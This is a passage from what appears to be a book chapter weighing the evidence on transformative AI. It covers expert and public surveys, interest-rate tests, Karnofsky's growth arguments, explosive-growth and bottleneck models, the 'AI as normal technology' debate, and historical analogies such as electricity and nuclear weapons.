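One of the chapter's most striking numbers is wrong. Its list of highlights gives the experts' forecast as generative AI assisting 80% of American work hours by 2030, compared with the public's 10%. That is more than four times the experts' median of 18% given in the text of the chapter, and only the lower figure fits the other results. The chapter puts the gap between experts and the public at 8.2 percentage points. It also reports that a forecast just above 30% placed an expert in the top quarter, which would be impossible if half of them had said 80% or more.

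Experts are also more optimistic about AI than the public. In Pew Research Center surveys, 73% of AI experts but only 23% of American adults thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. These answers are about whether the change will be good, so they are weak evidence of how large it will be. Pew's experts were people who had written for or presented at AI conferences, so selection affects their answers too.

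### Ridicule, waiting and suspicion

People answer surveys in private, but someone who thinks the world may be about to change has reasons to keep quiet in company. Everyone else may take that silence as a sign that there is nothing to worry about.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the classic case for this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He started with an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke began to enter a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. When three real participants sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of groups. If each participant had been as likely to report it as a student alone, the figure would have been about 98%.

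Each person in such a group tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and sees only other people looking calm. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm solves this problem even though it is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. Everyone knows that the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thought AGI would have no such alarm. Each new ability would seem unremarkable once it arrived, and people would keep waiting for a sign that made it respectable to worry.

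The experiment shows that other people's calm is poor evidence that there is no fire. But people in a room without smoke are calm too, so this argument doesn't establish whether we are in danger. In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace replied that people often respond to a danger as evidence builds up, without any single alarm. The panel's superforecasters raised their expectations a good deal in nine months, which supports her view, although they did so in a survey, where nobody was watching.

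Fear of ridicule is hard to measure, and the better evidence on it comes from research on climate change. In 2016 the psychologists Nathaniel Geiger and Janet Swim found that people worried about climate change were less willing to discuss it when they wrongly believed that others didn't share their concern, partly because they expected to seem less competent. Some of this probably applies to AI too. A manager who wants to know what a team really expects should probably collect answers anonymously before the meeting, rather than ask for a show of hands.

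People who talk publicly about AI can also follow one another's views. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a post that tracks well-known forecasters, found that nearly all of those who changed their AGI dates during 2025 moved them later, and that everyone who changed theirs between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. They may all have been responding sensibly to the same news, but they may also have been influenced by reading one another, in which case a dozen changed forecasts are closer to two or three independent pieces of evidence.

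Then there is the suspicion that it is all marketing. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov in late 2025, and only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*. Independent experts did much better, at 43%. The question was about decisions rather than predictions, so it is only indirect evidence that people dismiss the companies' forecasts as advertising. (The finding is a little more believable because an AI company published it.)

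This suspicion is partly justified. A company that needs investors might announce a coming revolution whether or not one was coming, so its announcement should persuade us less than the same forecast from someone with nothing to sell. But the announcement should not make us think a revolution is less likely, because self-interested claims can be true, as when oil companies say that people will need petrol next year.

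### What interest rates suggest

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so some economists prefer to look at what investors expect. The efficient-market hypothesis (EMH) holds that prices already reflect what investors know. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed checking long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation), which they argued would be high if investors expected transformative AI.

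People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead have even less reason to save. With fewer savers and more borrowers, interest rates rise in both cases. A standard formula in economics expresses this as:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and expected growth is 2%, the real interest rate should be 3%. If everyone expected growth of 20%, the rate should be 21%. Through 2025, thirty-year inflation-protected American government bonds paid between about 2% and 3%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from similar rates in 2023 that investors did not expect transformative AI within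 30 years.

They preferred interest rates to the share prices of AI companies because share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth would raise the companies' profits, but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today, and human extinction would end profits altogether.

The test is much weaker at detecting a belief that transformation is merely possible. Suppose growth either stays at 2% for 30 years or jumps to 20% after the first ten, with the same impatience and γ as before and no risk of extinction. A thirty-year bond is worth more to its owner if growth stays slow, because they will need the money more. The slow future therefore affects the bond's price much more than the fast one does, and a small chance of fast growth changes the interest rate very little.

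| Investors' credence in the jump to 20% | Thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 35% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 100% | 15.0% |

If investors gave transformation a 10% chance, interest rates would look almost the same as if they had never considered it. Even the expert panel's 35% would raise rates by only 1.4 percentage points, and rates move by more than that for other reasons. The same American bonds yielded less than zero in late 2021 and more than 2% two years later, mainly because the central bank was fighting inflation.

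There are other objections. If AI's owners take most of the gains, ordinary workers who expect transformation may also expect to lose their wages and so save more, which would push rates down. Even investors who are sure the market is wrong may be unable to profit from it, since someone who bets on higher rates fifteen years too early could lose everything before rates rise. Investors may also be slow to learn about the long run, like Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson's simulated forecasters.

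In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas we would expect them to rise if each release had convinced investors that explosive growth was coming. In their model, the fall means investors either lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. There were few releases to study, though, and a release can also disappoint people who had expected more. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Caleb Maresca modelled a world in which people who are already wealthy when the AI arrives control most of its labour. One-year interest rates in that model rose to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% otherwise. Real rates have been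 nowhere near that high, so investors either don't expect such a world soon or don't behave like the households in the model.

### How much weight each group deserves

The views of Anthropic's staff deserve the most weight on what AI models can do now and what the next ones will do, because staff use the models before anyone else. Their views deserve much less weight on unemployment in 2030, which depends on hospitals, builders and governments, which they know no better than other people do. Ignoring them because they have a stake would be a mistake, but treating their 91% as 91% certainty would be a larger one.

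The expert panel is the best starting point for estimating the chance of a transformed world by 2040. Its experts know the technology, its superforecasters have good records and mostly don't have careers in AI, and the two groups' estimates were within a few percentage points of each other. That agreement is stronger evidence than agreement within one company, although both groups have underestimated AI before. Someone with no special knowledge could reasonably start at about a third and then adjust for reasons they can state. Someone whose estimate is 2% or 95% may be right, but they should be able to name something the panel has missed.

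People know most about their own work. A nurse who says that AI could take over a tenth of her job has probably thought about lifting patients, which computer scientists answering a survey might overlook. The public's predictions of when AI will reach technical milestones are less useful, since most people have had little reason to follow the field.

Low interest rates are good evidence that investors as a whole are not confident of explosive growth within a few decades. Someone who puts the chance of such growth at 90% should lower their estimate in response, but someone at 10% has almost no reason to change theirs.

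The silence of friends and colleagues about transformative AI deserves hardly any weight. They may have considered the idea and rejected it, never thought about it, or be waiting for someone else to bring it up, and asking them would show which.

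## Testing the assumption that the future will resemble the present

The assumption that the future will resemble the present is a forecast, and it needs evidence like any other. Many people treat it as the safe assumption and ask for evidence only from those who predict a transformed world, not from those who predict that 2060 will be much like today. The assumption works well over a year or two, but it needs more justification the further ahead it is applied.

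### Why every long-run future looks strange

Karnofsky argues in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* that no view of the long run is ordinary.

1. Either humanity, or machines descended from it, will one day settle much of the galaxy, or this will never happen.
2. If it happens soon, people alive today live at the very start of the period in which a nearly lifeless galaxy fills up. Karnofsky thinks AI could make this possible within the century.
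3. If it happens much later, we still live near the start. On a chart of the galaxy's whole history, a delay of 500 years, or even 100,000, is narrower than a pixel.
4. If it never happens, something must prevent it. Interstellar settlement may be impossible, people may not want it, or humanity may die out without leaving any intelligent machines. Karnofsky gives such possibilities a combined chance of more than 50%, but he would find it very strange to call them overwhelmingly likely.

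He adds that the galaxy looks empty even though life has had billions of years to spread through it. He favours the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would make our position unusual whatever we do next. He would be much less confident if we found signs of intelligent life elsewhere, because whatever had stopped those species from spreading would probably stop us too.

The fourth step is the weakest. It isn't wild to believe that nobody will bother with settlement because it is slow, expensive and pointless, and a person could be 90% confident of this without claiming any certainty about physics or aliens. Karnofsky has a stronger argument against someone who gives settlement no chance at all.

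Because of its third step, the argument also gives no positive reason to expect AI to transform the world by 2100. Someone can expect humanity to settle the galaxy in 100,000 years and still expect their grandchildren to commute, pay rent and retire at 70. The argument does weaken one objection to transformative AI, that any prediction so strange must be false. Karnofsky says that objection was probably the biggest reason for his own long scepticism.

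### Two per cent a year for 8,200 years

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, argues that even the ordinary growth of recent decades can't last. He assumes growth of 2% a year after inflation, roughly the rate of the richest countries. After 8,200 years, the economy has grown by a factor of

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms. Karnofsky divides a high estimate of its mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind, and gets about 5.4 × 10^69. Nobody could reach another large galaxy in 8,200 years without travelling faster than light, so every atom in ours would have to support more than five economies the size of today's.

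Some readers objected that value doesn't have to use up matter, since a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky replies in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* with a deliberately generous example. He supposes that the best second of a person's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, that every second of a whole year is that good, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person having such a year. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that level of value in about 9,150 years, and 1,200 years later each person's year would have to be 20 billion times better still. He accepts that this doesn't prove such growth is impossible, but asks why anyone should expect a trend a couple of hundred years old to last another 10,000.

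A related calculation uses energy instead of money. According to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, steady growth in energy use would require the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years. In a little over 400 years, the waste heat would boil water at the Earth's surface, whatever the energy source. An economy can grow faster than its energy use, but only as long as people keep finding ways to use energy more efficiently.

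These calculations are strong evidence that growth of 2% a year will end within about 10,000 years. They don't show when it will end, or whether it will speed up first. Karnofsky lists three possibilities: stagnation, in which growth fades away; explosion, in which it accelerates until it hits the limits; and collapse. A slow decline in growth over thousands of years would be consistent with the arithmetic. If 2% growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it ending in this one would be about 1.2%. So someone can accept everything in the essay and still predict 2% growth until 2100.

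### Which part of the past to project

Karnofsky plots the same economic data over two time spans. The chart that starts in 1950 shows a nearly straight line, which is easy to extend into the future. In the chart that starts in 5000 BC, the line is almost flat for millennia and then turns steeply upwards. Someone who extrapolates from recent decades will therefore expect steady growth, while extrapolating from all of recorded history suggests acceleration.

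Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes the longer record of economic growth as a series of "growth modes", each with a fairly steady doubling time.

| | Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 225,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | About 900 years | 0.08% |
| Industry | About 15 years | 4.7% |
| The richest countries today | 35 years | 2% |
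| "Explosive" growth, as economists usually define it | 2.6 years | 30% |

The first three rows are Hanson's estimates for the whole world, so the industrial figure includes growing populations and poor countries catching up. In his account, the economy grew a few hundredfold in each of the first two modes before giving way to a mode that was 60 to 250 times faster. If that happened again, the economy would double every few weeks.

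The base rate for another such change depends heavily on how one counts. There have been two in the roughly 12,000 years since farming began, which implies about a 1% chance of another between now and 2100. One could instead count by economic growth, with a new mode arriving each time the economy grows a few hundredfold, or about every eight doublings. At recent world growth of about 3% a year, the economy will double about three more times by 2100, which makes the chance about a third. Both figures use the same history, and with only two cases there is no good way to choose between them.

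David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a smooth curve to the record instead, and his curve reaches infinity this century. Karnofsky takes this to mean that the economy would grow as fast as possible until it hit its limits. But such curves have a poor track record. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population, and their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day passed last month with about 8.3 billion people alive.

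The population curve fitted the past well because, for most of history, more people had more ideas, which produced more food, which fed more people. This cycle ended during the twentieth century as richer families chose to have fewer children, and population growth began to slow in the 1960s. Nobody could have predicted the slowdown by extending the curve.

The early data are also doubtful. Nobody measured the world economy in 5000 BC, and most estimates multiply a guess about population by a guess about income. Ben Garfinkel examined the evidence in 2020 and argued that it is too poor to distinguish a steady acceleration from a long period of slow growth followed by one jump, the industrial revolution. If there was only one jump, the claim that growth accelerates rests on a single event, which is weak support for a forecast.

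### The objection from living at a special time

A doubter can object that a claim to live at the turning point of history is improbable from the start. If humanity lasts another million years, there will be 10,000 more centuries, and a century picked at random would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most important. Many people have believed that they lived at such a moment, and nearly all of them were wrong. Karnofsky raises the objection himself, writing that it seems far more likely that he has delusions of grandeur. The philosopher William MacAskill made a more formal version of the argument in 2019.

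The objection is a good one against someone who claims without evidence that this century matters most. It is much weaker against the claim that AI will be transformative. That claim only requires a change as large as two that have already happened, including the industrial revolution, and such a change can occur without being the most important event of all time.

We also know much about our century that we wouldn't know about one picked at random. If Karnofsky's limit is right, only about 82 more centuries can grow as fast as this one. If the most important century is one of the fast-growing ones, this century's chance of being it rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 82. Evidence that is twenty times more likely to appear in the most important century than in the others would then raise that chance to about 20%. The weak point is the assumption about fast growth, because the decisive century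 might be a slow one in which a government or a religion permanently settles something. Still, the example shows that ordinary observations can quickly overcome a very low starting probability.

Karnofsky's other answer is that the doubter's alternatives also put us at an unusual time, as in his argument about the galaxy. That is a fair reply to someone who compares our time with all of cosmic history, but it doesn't help much with someone who compares it with the last few centuries, each of which had people who were sure the end was near.

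### How AI could speed up growth

A mechanism would be a stronger reason to expect acceleration, and economists have described one. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a paper from the research group Epoch AI, reviews the arguments. AI could restore the loop that broke when families became smaller. A company can spend its profits on more machines but can't manufacture more people. If AI could do people's work, the company could also buy AI workers, including researchers.

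Suppose the economy doubles its machines and its AI workers. Output should roughly double, as it would if someone built a second copy of every factory and office. The extra researchers also produce new ideas. Ideas get harder to find over time, and from an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by a factor of about 2^0.32, or 1.25. Twice the inputs therefore produce 2.5 times the output, which pays for the next doubling sooner than the last. In general, growth accelerates if

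0.32 + β > 1

where β measures how much output rises when machines and AI workers increase. If β is 1, doubling them doubles output. Growth still accelerates as long as β is above 0.68, which means that doubling them has to raise output by a little over 60%.

Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a route to explosive growth that requires many cheap AI workers but no new ideas. They estimated that enough computing power to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that price, an economy that invested 20% of its income, a share that many countries have saved, could grow by more than 30% a year. The estimate depends heavily on how much computing a brain does. If the true figure is ten times higher, which is within the range that researchers consider plausible, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. However, the price of computing hardware was halving about every two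 and a half years, and at that rate a tenfold difference would disappear in a little over eight years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the robots that AI workers would need for physical work such as laying bricks.

### The tasks that AI cannot do

The main economic objection is that output is limited by whichever step in production improves least. A house needs plans, a permit, bricks and roofers. If software draws up the plans for free, houses get slightly cheaper, but people still have to wait for roofers. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this idea into a model of AI and growth in 2018. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, growth in such a model can stay limited even when nearly everything is automated.

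Erdil and Besiroglu use a simple formula for the size of the effect. Assume that AI does its share of tasks in unlimited quantity, and that everyone moves to the tasks that are left. Then output rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ share of tasks left to people)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily plenty of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. Estimates for machines and labour in the United States run from 0.45 to 0.87. Lower values mean tighter bottlenecks.

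| Share of tasks AI does | Growth in output if σ is 1/2 | Growth in output if σ is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.04-fold | 1.03-fold |
| 50% | 4-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 75% | 16-fold | 8-fold |
| 90% | 100-fold | 32-fold |
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 1,000-fold |

In this table, automating the first few tasks barely matters, but automating the last few matters enormously because each one removes a bottleneck on everything else. In the middle column, if AI takes over one more percentage point of today's tasks every year, growth is 2% in the first year and still only about 4% after 50 years, but it passes 30% in the 93rd year. An economist in that world would see normal growth for decades. The absence of an acceleration today is therefore only weak evidence against one later. It isn't evidence for one either, since AI might never get past the first half of the table.

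The most careful sceptical estimates start near the top of the table. Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, assumed that AI would profitably take over about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of less than 0.7% over the decade. That follows from his assumptions, but they date from 2024, and someone who expects AI agents to do half of all office work would use very different numbers. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti fitted a weak-links model to American economic history. In their model, automation speeds up growth over the next 75 years, but so slowly that output is only about 4% higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and about 19% higher in 2060.

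Physical limits seem less of an obstacle than they might at first. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as humanity uses, and that towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. That leaves room for a hundredfold expansion even without gains in efficiency, which would take about 18 years at 30% growth a year. Building things quickly enough may be harder. China's fastest annual growth was about 15%, half the rate needed.

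Governments could also hold AI back. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt this would last, because any country that broke from the others would gain so much. From the 1780s Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from being exported, but smugglers got both out, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. Nuclear power counts against their view, since regulation restricted it for decades in many countries. But they expect AI to be more like nuclear weapons, which governments have wanted too much to give up.

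Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth and find none decisive. But if nine independent objections each had a 10% chance of being right, there would be only a 39% chance that all nine were wrong. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that several of the objections depend on how tight the bottlenecks are, so the true figure should be higher. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, gave explosive growth about a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. Davidson's estimate assumes that the AI is developed and theirs does not, so the two are further apart than they look.

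### The case for a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for continuity on the steps between a laboratory result and a changed economy, not on a trend line. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and then organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. They argue that each step has its own speed limit, so faster progress at the first does little to speed up the last.

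Their favourite example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors hardly affected productivity. Factory owners gained little by simply replacing a steam engine with a motor. The gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines, which required new buildings, new ways of training workers and a lot of trial and error.

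Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, in order to make decisions about them. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A tool for spotting sepsis from the health-software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis, information that doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet recognised the condition.

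They also think that the outside world limits how fast AI can learn. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, became better at chess than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because a crash can kill someone. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra distinguishes two causes of this delay. Developers have to wait for real experience to accumulate, and the public may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

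Statistics on use can overstate how much has changed. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Test scores are also a poor guide to change. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam tests memory of the law much more than judgement about a client's case.

These arguments explain why change might be slow, but even slow change could bring unusually fast growth. If AI eventually did 90% of today's tasks and output rose a hundredfold, as in the table, spreading the rise over 40 years would still mean growth of 12% a year. Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore also depends on their claim that when a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap and people move to work that machines can't yet do, some of which doesn't exist today. On their account, new tasks keep appearing, so the share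 left to people never shrinks to nothing. They expect much of the new work to be telling AI systems what to do and checking the results, just as factory workers now supervise machines that replaced manual labour.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu mainly about whether AI will learn new tasks as fast as people invent them. If it does, the bottlenecks disappear and growth can explode. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right, even about very capable AI, if people keep finding valuable work that it can't do.

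### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed, and what critics say

In September 2025 the two clarified their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view, because they had never predicted that abilities would stop improving. They also distinguished releasing a technology (deployment) from people taking it up (diffusion). OpenAI gave hundreds of millions of people access to "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, but almost a year later fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. The two expected 2027 to look much like 2025. They admitted that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

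That exception had become more prominent by July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as self-improving AI. He took that possibility seriously but thought no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also called AI "a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution", so by Karnofsky's definition he expects transformative AI, though over decades and with people still in charge of it.

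*Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether past transitions are a guide even to a slow AI transition. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work. If machines take over mental work too, it isn't obvious what people would move to next. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will specify tasks and supervise AI, but this assumes that AI will be worse than people at those jobs. Employers might still prefer human supervisors for legal reasons or because they trust them more, but that would be a choice about who is in charge, and it could change.

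Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't forecast elections or persuade people to act against their own interests much better than teams of trained people using simple tools. They think people are already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve. Scott Alexander replied that this would be a remarkable coincidence, because human abilities evolved on the African savannah, where natural selection didn't favour accurate political forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes mostly from tools and training, and that AI is one of the tools. This defence makes the prediction harder to test, because every improvement in AI can also count as an improvement in people. A contest between unaided AI and a team of experienced forecasters would be easy to run and would still be informative.

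oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but like other charges of wishful thinking, it doesn't tell us how fast hospitals and law firms will change.

Derek Thompson accepts the argument about jobs but not the one about danger. In a reply of May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise itself around a new system, but a criminal can use it immediately. They hope stronger defences will provide that protection instead. So a person could reasonably expect both ordinary economic growth and some very unusual events in the 2030s.

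The newest evidence concerns the exception Narayanan allows for. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved as much on benchmarks in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio is sceptical, and notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report, redacted the most useful evidence and was about to sell shares to the public.

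Even if the estimate is right, it measures only the first of Narayanan and Kapoor's steps, at a company with strong reasons to adopt its own product quickly. A doubling in the pace of AI research would be strong evidence that AI can speed up its own development, but much weaker evidence against the view that hospitals, courts and building sites will take decades to catch up. The best test of that view is how many hours of work AI does in such places each year, and whether the people who used to do that work have found other work that AI can't do.

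## Choosing analogies and thought experiments

Nobody has lived in a world transformed by AI, so anyone picturing one has to start from something familiar. Narayanan and Kapoor start from electricity and expect decades of gradual change. People who start from the atomic bomb or the weeks before the pandemic expect something very different. A comparison can improve a forecast only if the two things being compared work the same way.

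### What makes an analogy informative

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the best-known account of how people understand analogies, the psychologist Dedre Gentner argued that people carry over the relations between things from a familiar subject to a less familiar one, and drop the things' own features. When a teacher says that an atom is like the solar system, pupils conclude that the electrons go around the nucleus because it attracts them, as the sun attracts the planets. They don't conclude that the nucleus is yellow and hot.

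People also prefer relations that belong to a connected system. They leave out that the sun is hotter than the planets, because that relation has nothing to do with why the planets orbit.

Gentner's theory describes how people interpret an analogy, but a well-formed analogy can still be wrong. According to the physics of 1911, an electron orbiting a nucleus as a planet orbits the sun should have lost energy and spiralled inwards almost at once. Planets don't do this, so studying them would not have revealed the problem. Anyone using an analogy has to check separately that the cause in the familiar case is also present in the new one.

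The *analogy bank for ai safety*, a collection on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example of an argument that needs this check. The argument is that governments should regulate AI because they regulate cigarettes, and AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good. The conclusion follows only if AI and cigarettes are similar in the relevant ways, and which ways are relevant depends on why governments regulate cigarettes. If they do so because cigarettes are addictive, the analogy supports rules for AI companions but not for AI that designs computer chips.

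The first analogy that comes to mind may not be the most useful one. In experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also kill healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people solved the problem without help. About 30% solved it after reading a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending his troops down several roads at once. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, about 75% solved it.

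Gentner (2025) recounts in *Analogy* that such studies led psychologists to conclude that people tend to recall past cases that look similar on the surface, though others later disputed this. If that conclusion is right, talk of AI will mostly remind people of robots and earlier gadgets, and they may have to search deliberately for cases with similar causes.

### The industrial revolution and electricity

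These are the two most common historical comparisons for AI, and they lead to different expectations.

| | Industrial revolution | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| What maps | Machines take over work that people did, and help to produce more machines | One invention serves nearly every industry, and firms gain most after they reorganise |
| What fails to map | Steam engines replaced muscle and left thinking to people | Electricity needed new wires to every building, and a motor cannot plan a factory |
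| What to expect of AI | A lasting rise in the rate of growth, with whole trades disappearing | Little measurable effect for decades, then large gains, with most occupations surviving in a changed form |

The most important relation in the industrial column is a feedback loop. Early steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, which made coal cheaper, which made steam engines cheaper to run. AI that does AI research would form a similar loop. Without that loop, the analogy gives much less reason to expect growth to accelerate.

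The industrial revolution also suggests that ordinary people might wait a long time to benefit from advanced AI. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%.

People who agree on comparing AI to steam power can still disagree about whether today's workers are like the weavers of 1810 or like horses. If they are like the weavers, many will suffer but their grandchildren will find better jobs. The outlook is much worse if they are like horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, because horses had little to offer except muscle. People could also think, so they found other work, but we can't tell from the history of steam whether they will do so again.

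The case for comparing AI to electricity rests on how long factories took to benefit from electricity. Part of that delay came from having to build power lines. In the mid-1930s, roughly nine in ten American city homes had electricity but only about one in ten farms did, because power companies saw little profit in running lines to farms. AI reaches its users over the existing internet, so this cause of delay mostly doesn't apply, although data centres need a lot of new power lines.

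The other part of the delay came from reorganising the factories, and this does seem to apply to AI. A hospital that buys an AI system still has to retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. But AI agents may be able to do some of the reorganising themselves, which electric motors could not. If so, forty years is probably too long for AI, though leases, laws and habits would still take time to change.

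Someone can use one analogy for the eventual size of the change and the other for its timing, as Narayanan now does. The best way to choose between them would be to see whether AI keeps speeding up its own development, which electricity never did.

### Bombs, rival species and February 2020

People who worry about governments racing to build AI usually compare it to nuclear weapons. Matthijs Maas notes in LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* that this analogy draws attention to competition between states and to the spread of a dangerous technology. It describes the competition well, because a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to hurry. But it is a poor guide to controlling AI. A bomb requires scarce enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can count, whereas anyone who steals a trained AI model can copy the file. A bomb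 also has one use, while the same AI model might design a weapon or mark homework. So the analogy is more useful for predicting how governments will behave than how AI will change daily life.

Comparing AI with a second intelligent species helps people imagine losing control. Stuart Russell points out that the survival of gorillas now depends on humans, who are more intelligent, even though few humans wish gorillas any harm. If intelligence gave humans this power, machines more intelligent than us might gain similar power over us. But natural selection also gave humans a drive to survive and take territory, whereas developers train AI on human writing and keep the versions that people find useful. Researchers disagree about whether this process could produce a similar drive, and the comparison with gorillas doesn't resolve that disagreement.

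In his February 2026 essay *Something Big Is Happening*, which reached tens of millions of readers, Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, compared the present with February 2020. A few people were talking about a virus then while everyone else carried on as normal, and within weeks offices had closed. Shumer thought AI was at the same stage, when warnings sound overblown. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Shumer had given no data for his claims about how reliably AI now builds software, and that the METR trend Shumer relied on is based on tasks that AI completes only half the time.

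Comparing AI to a spreading virus captures steady doubling from a small base, which people tend to underestimate. But an infected person spreads a virus without deciding to, whereas a law firm has to choose an AI system, pay for it and persuade its lawyers to use it. AI is therefore less likely to cause a sudden change within weeks, even if its abilities are doubling.

Shumer's choice of outbreak matters too, because someone who remembers only 2020 will expect early warnings to come true. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Ebola could reach 1.4 million cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by the following January if nothing changed. The epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases, partly because people changed what they were doing. A fair comparison would include every outbreak that looked alarming at the same stage.

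### Whether a metaphor changes people's minds

Maas found 55 analogies that people use for AI and sorted them into five groups, by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or what side effects it has. The list includes brains, aliens, parrots, slaves, judges and pollution. He argues that each analogy makes some policies seem natural and others easy to overlook. For example, if lawmakers think of AI as a product, they will turn to product-safety law, which doesn't deal with risks that arise while a company is still developing the AI. He doesn't try to choose the best analogy.

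Maas also describes a disagreement about whether researchers should publish AI systems that criminals could misuse. Some argue by analogy with computer security, where publishing a flaw usually helps defenders because the software's maker can fix it and send out an update. No similar update can stop people from being fooled by convincing fake voices, so publishing a system that produces them may not help defenders.

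Experiments show that metaphors can affect opinion, usually modestly. In a 2011 study that Maas cites, participants read about crime in a city. Those told it was a "beast" favoured policing more than those told it was a "virus", who gave more weight to treating it like a public-health problem. But a majority of both groups favoured policing. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on this kind of framing and concluded that it is powerful but that its effects are not inevitable.

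In experiments, the way AI is presented sometimes changes what people think of it. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues ran an experiment within a nationally representative survey. People who read a description of AI as social progress supported it more than people who read a description of it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing film robots had no effect by themselves. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and Kim, 2025), 470 participants watched either no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion group believed more strongly that the models could have intentions or remember things, and a second study with 604 people found the same.

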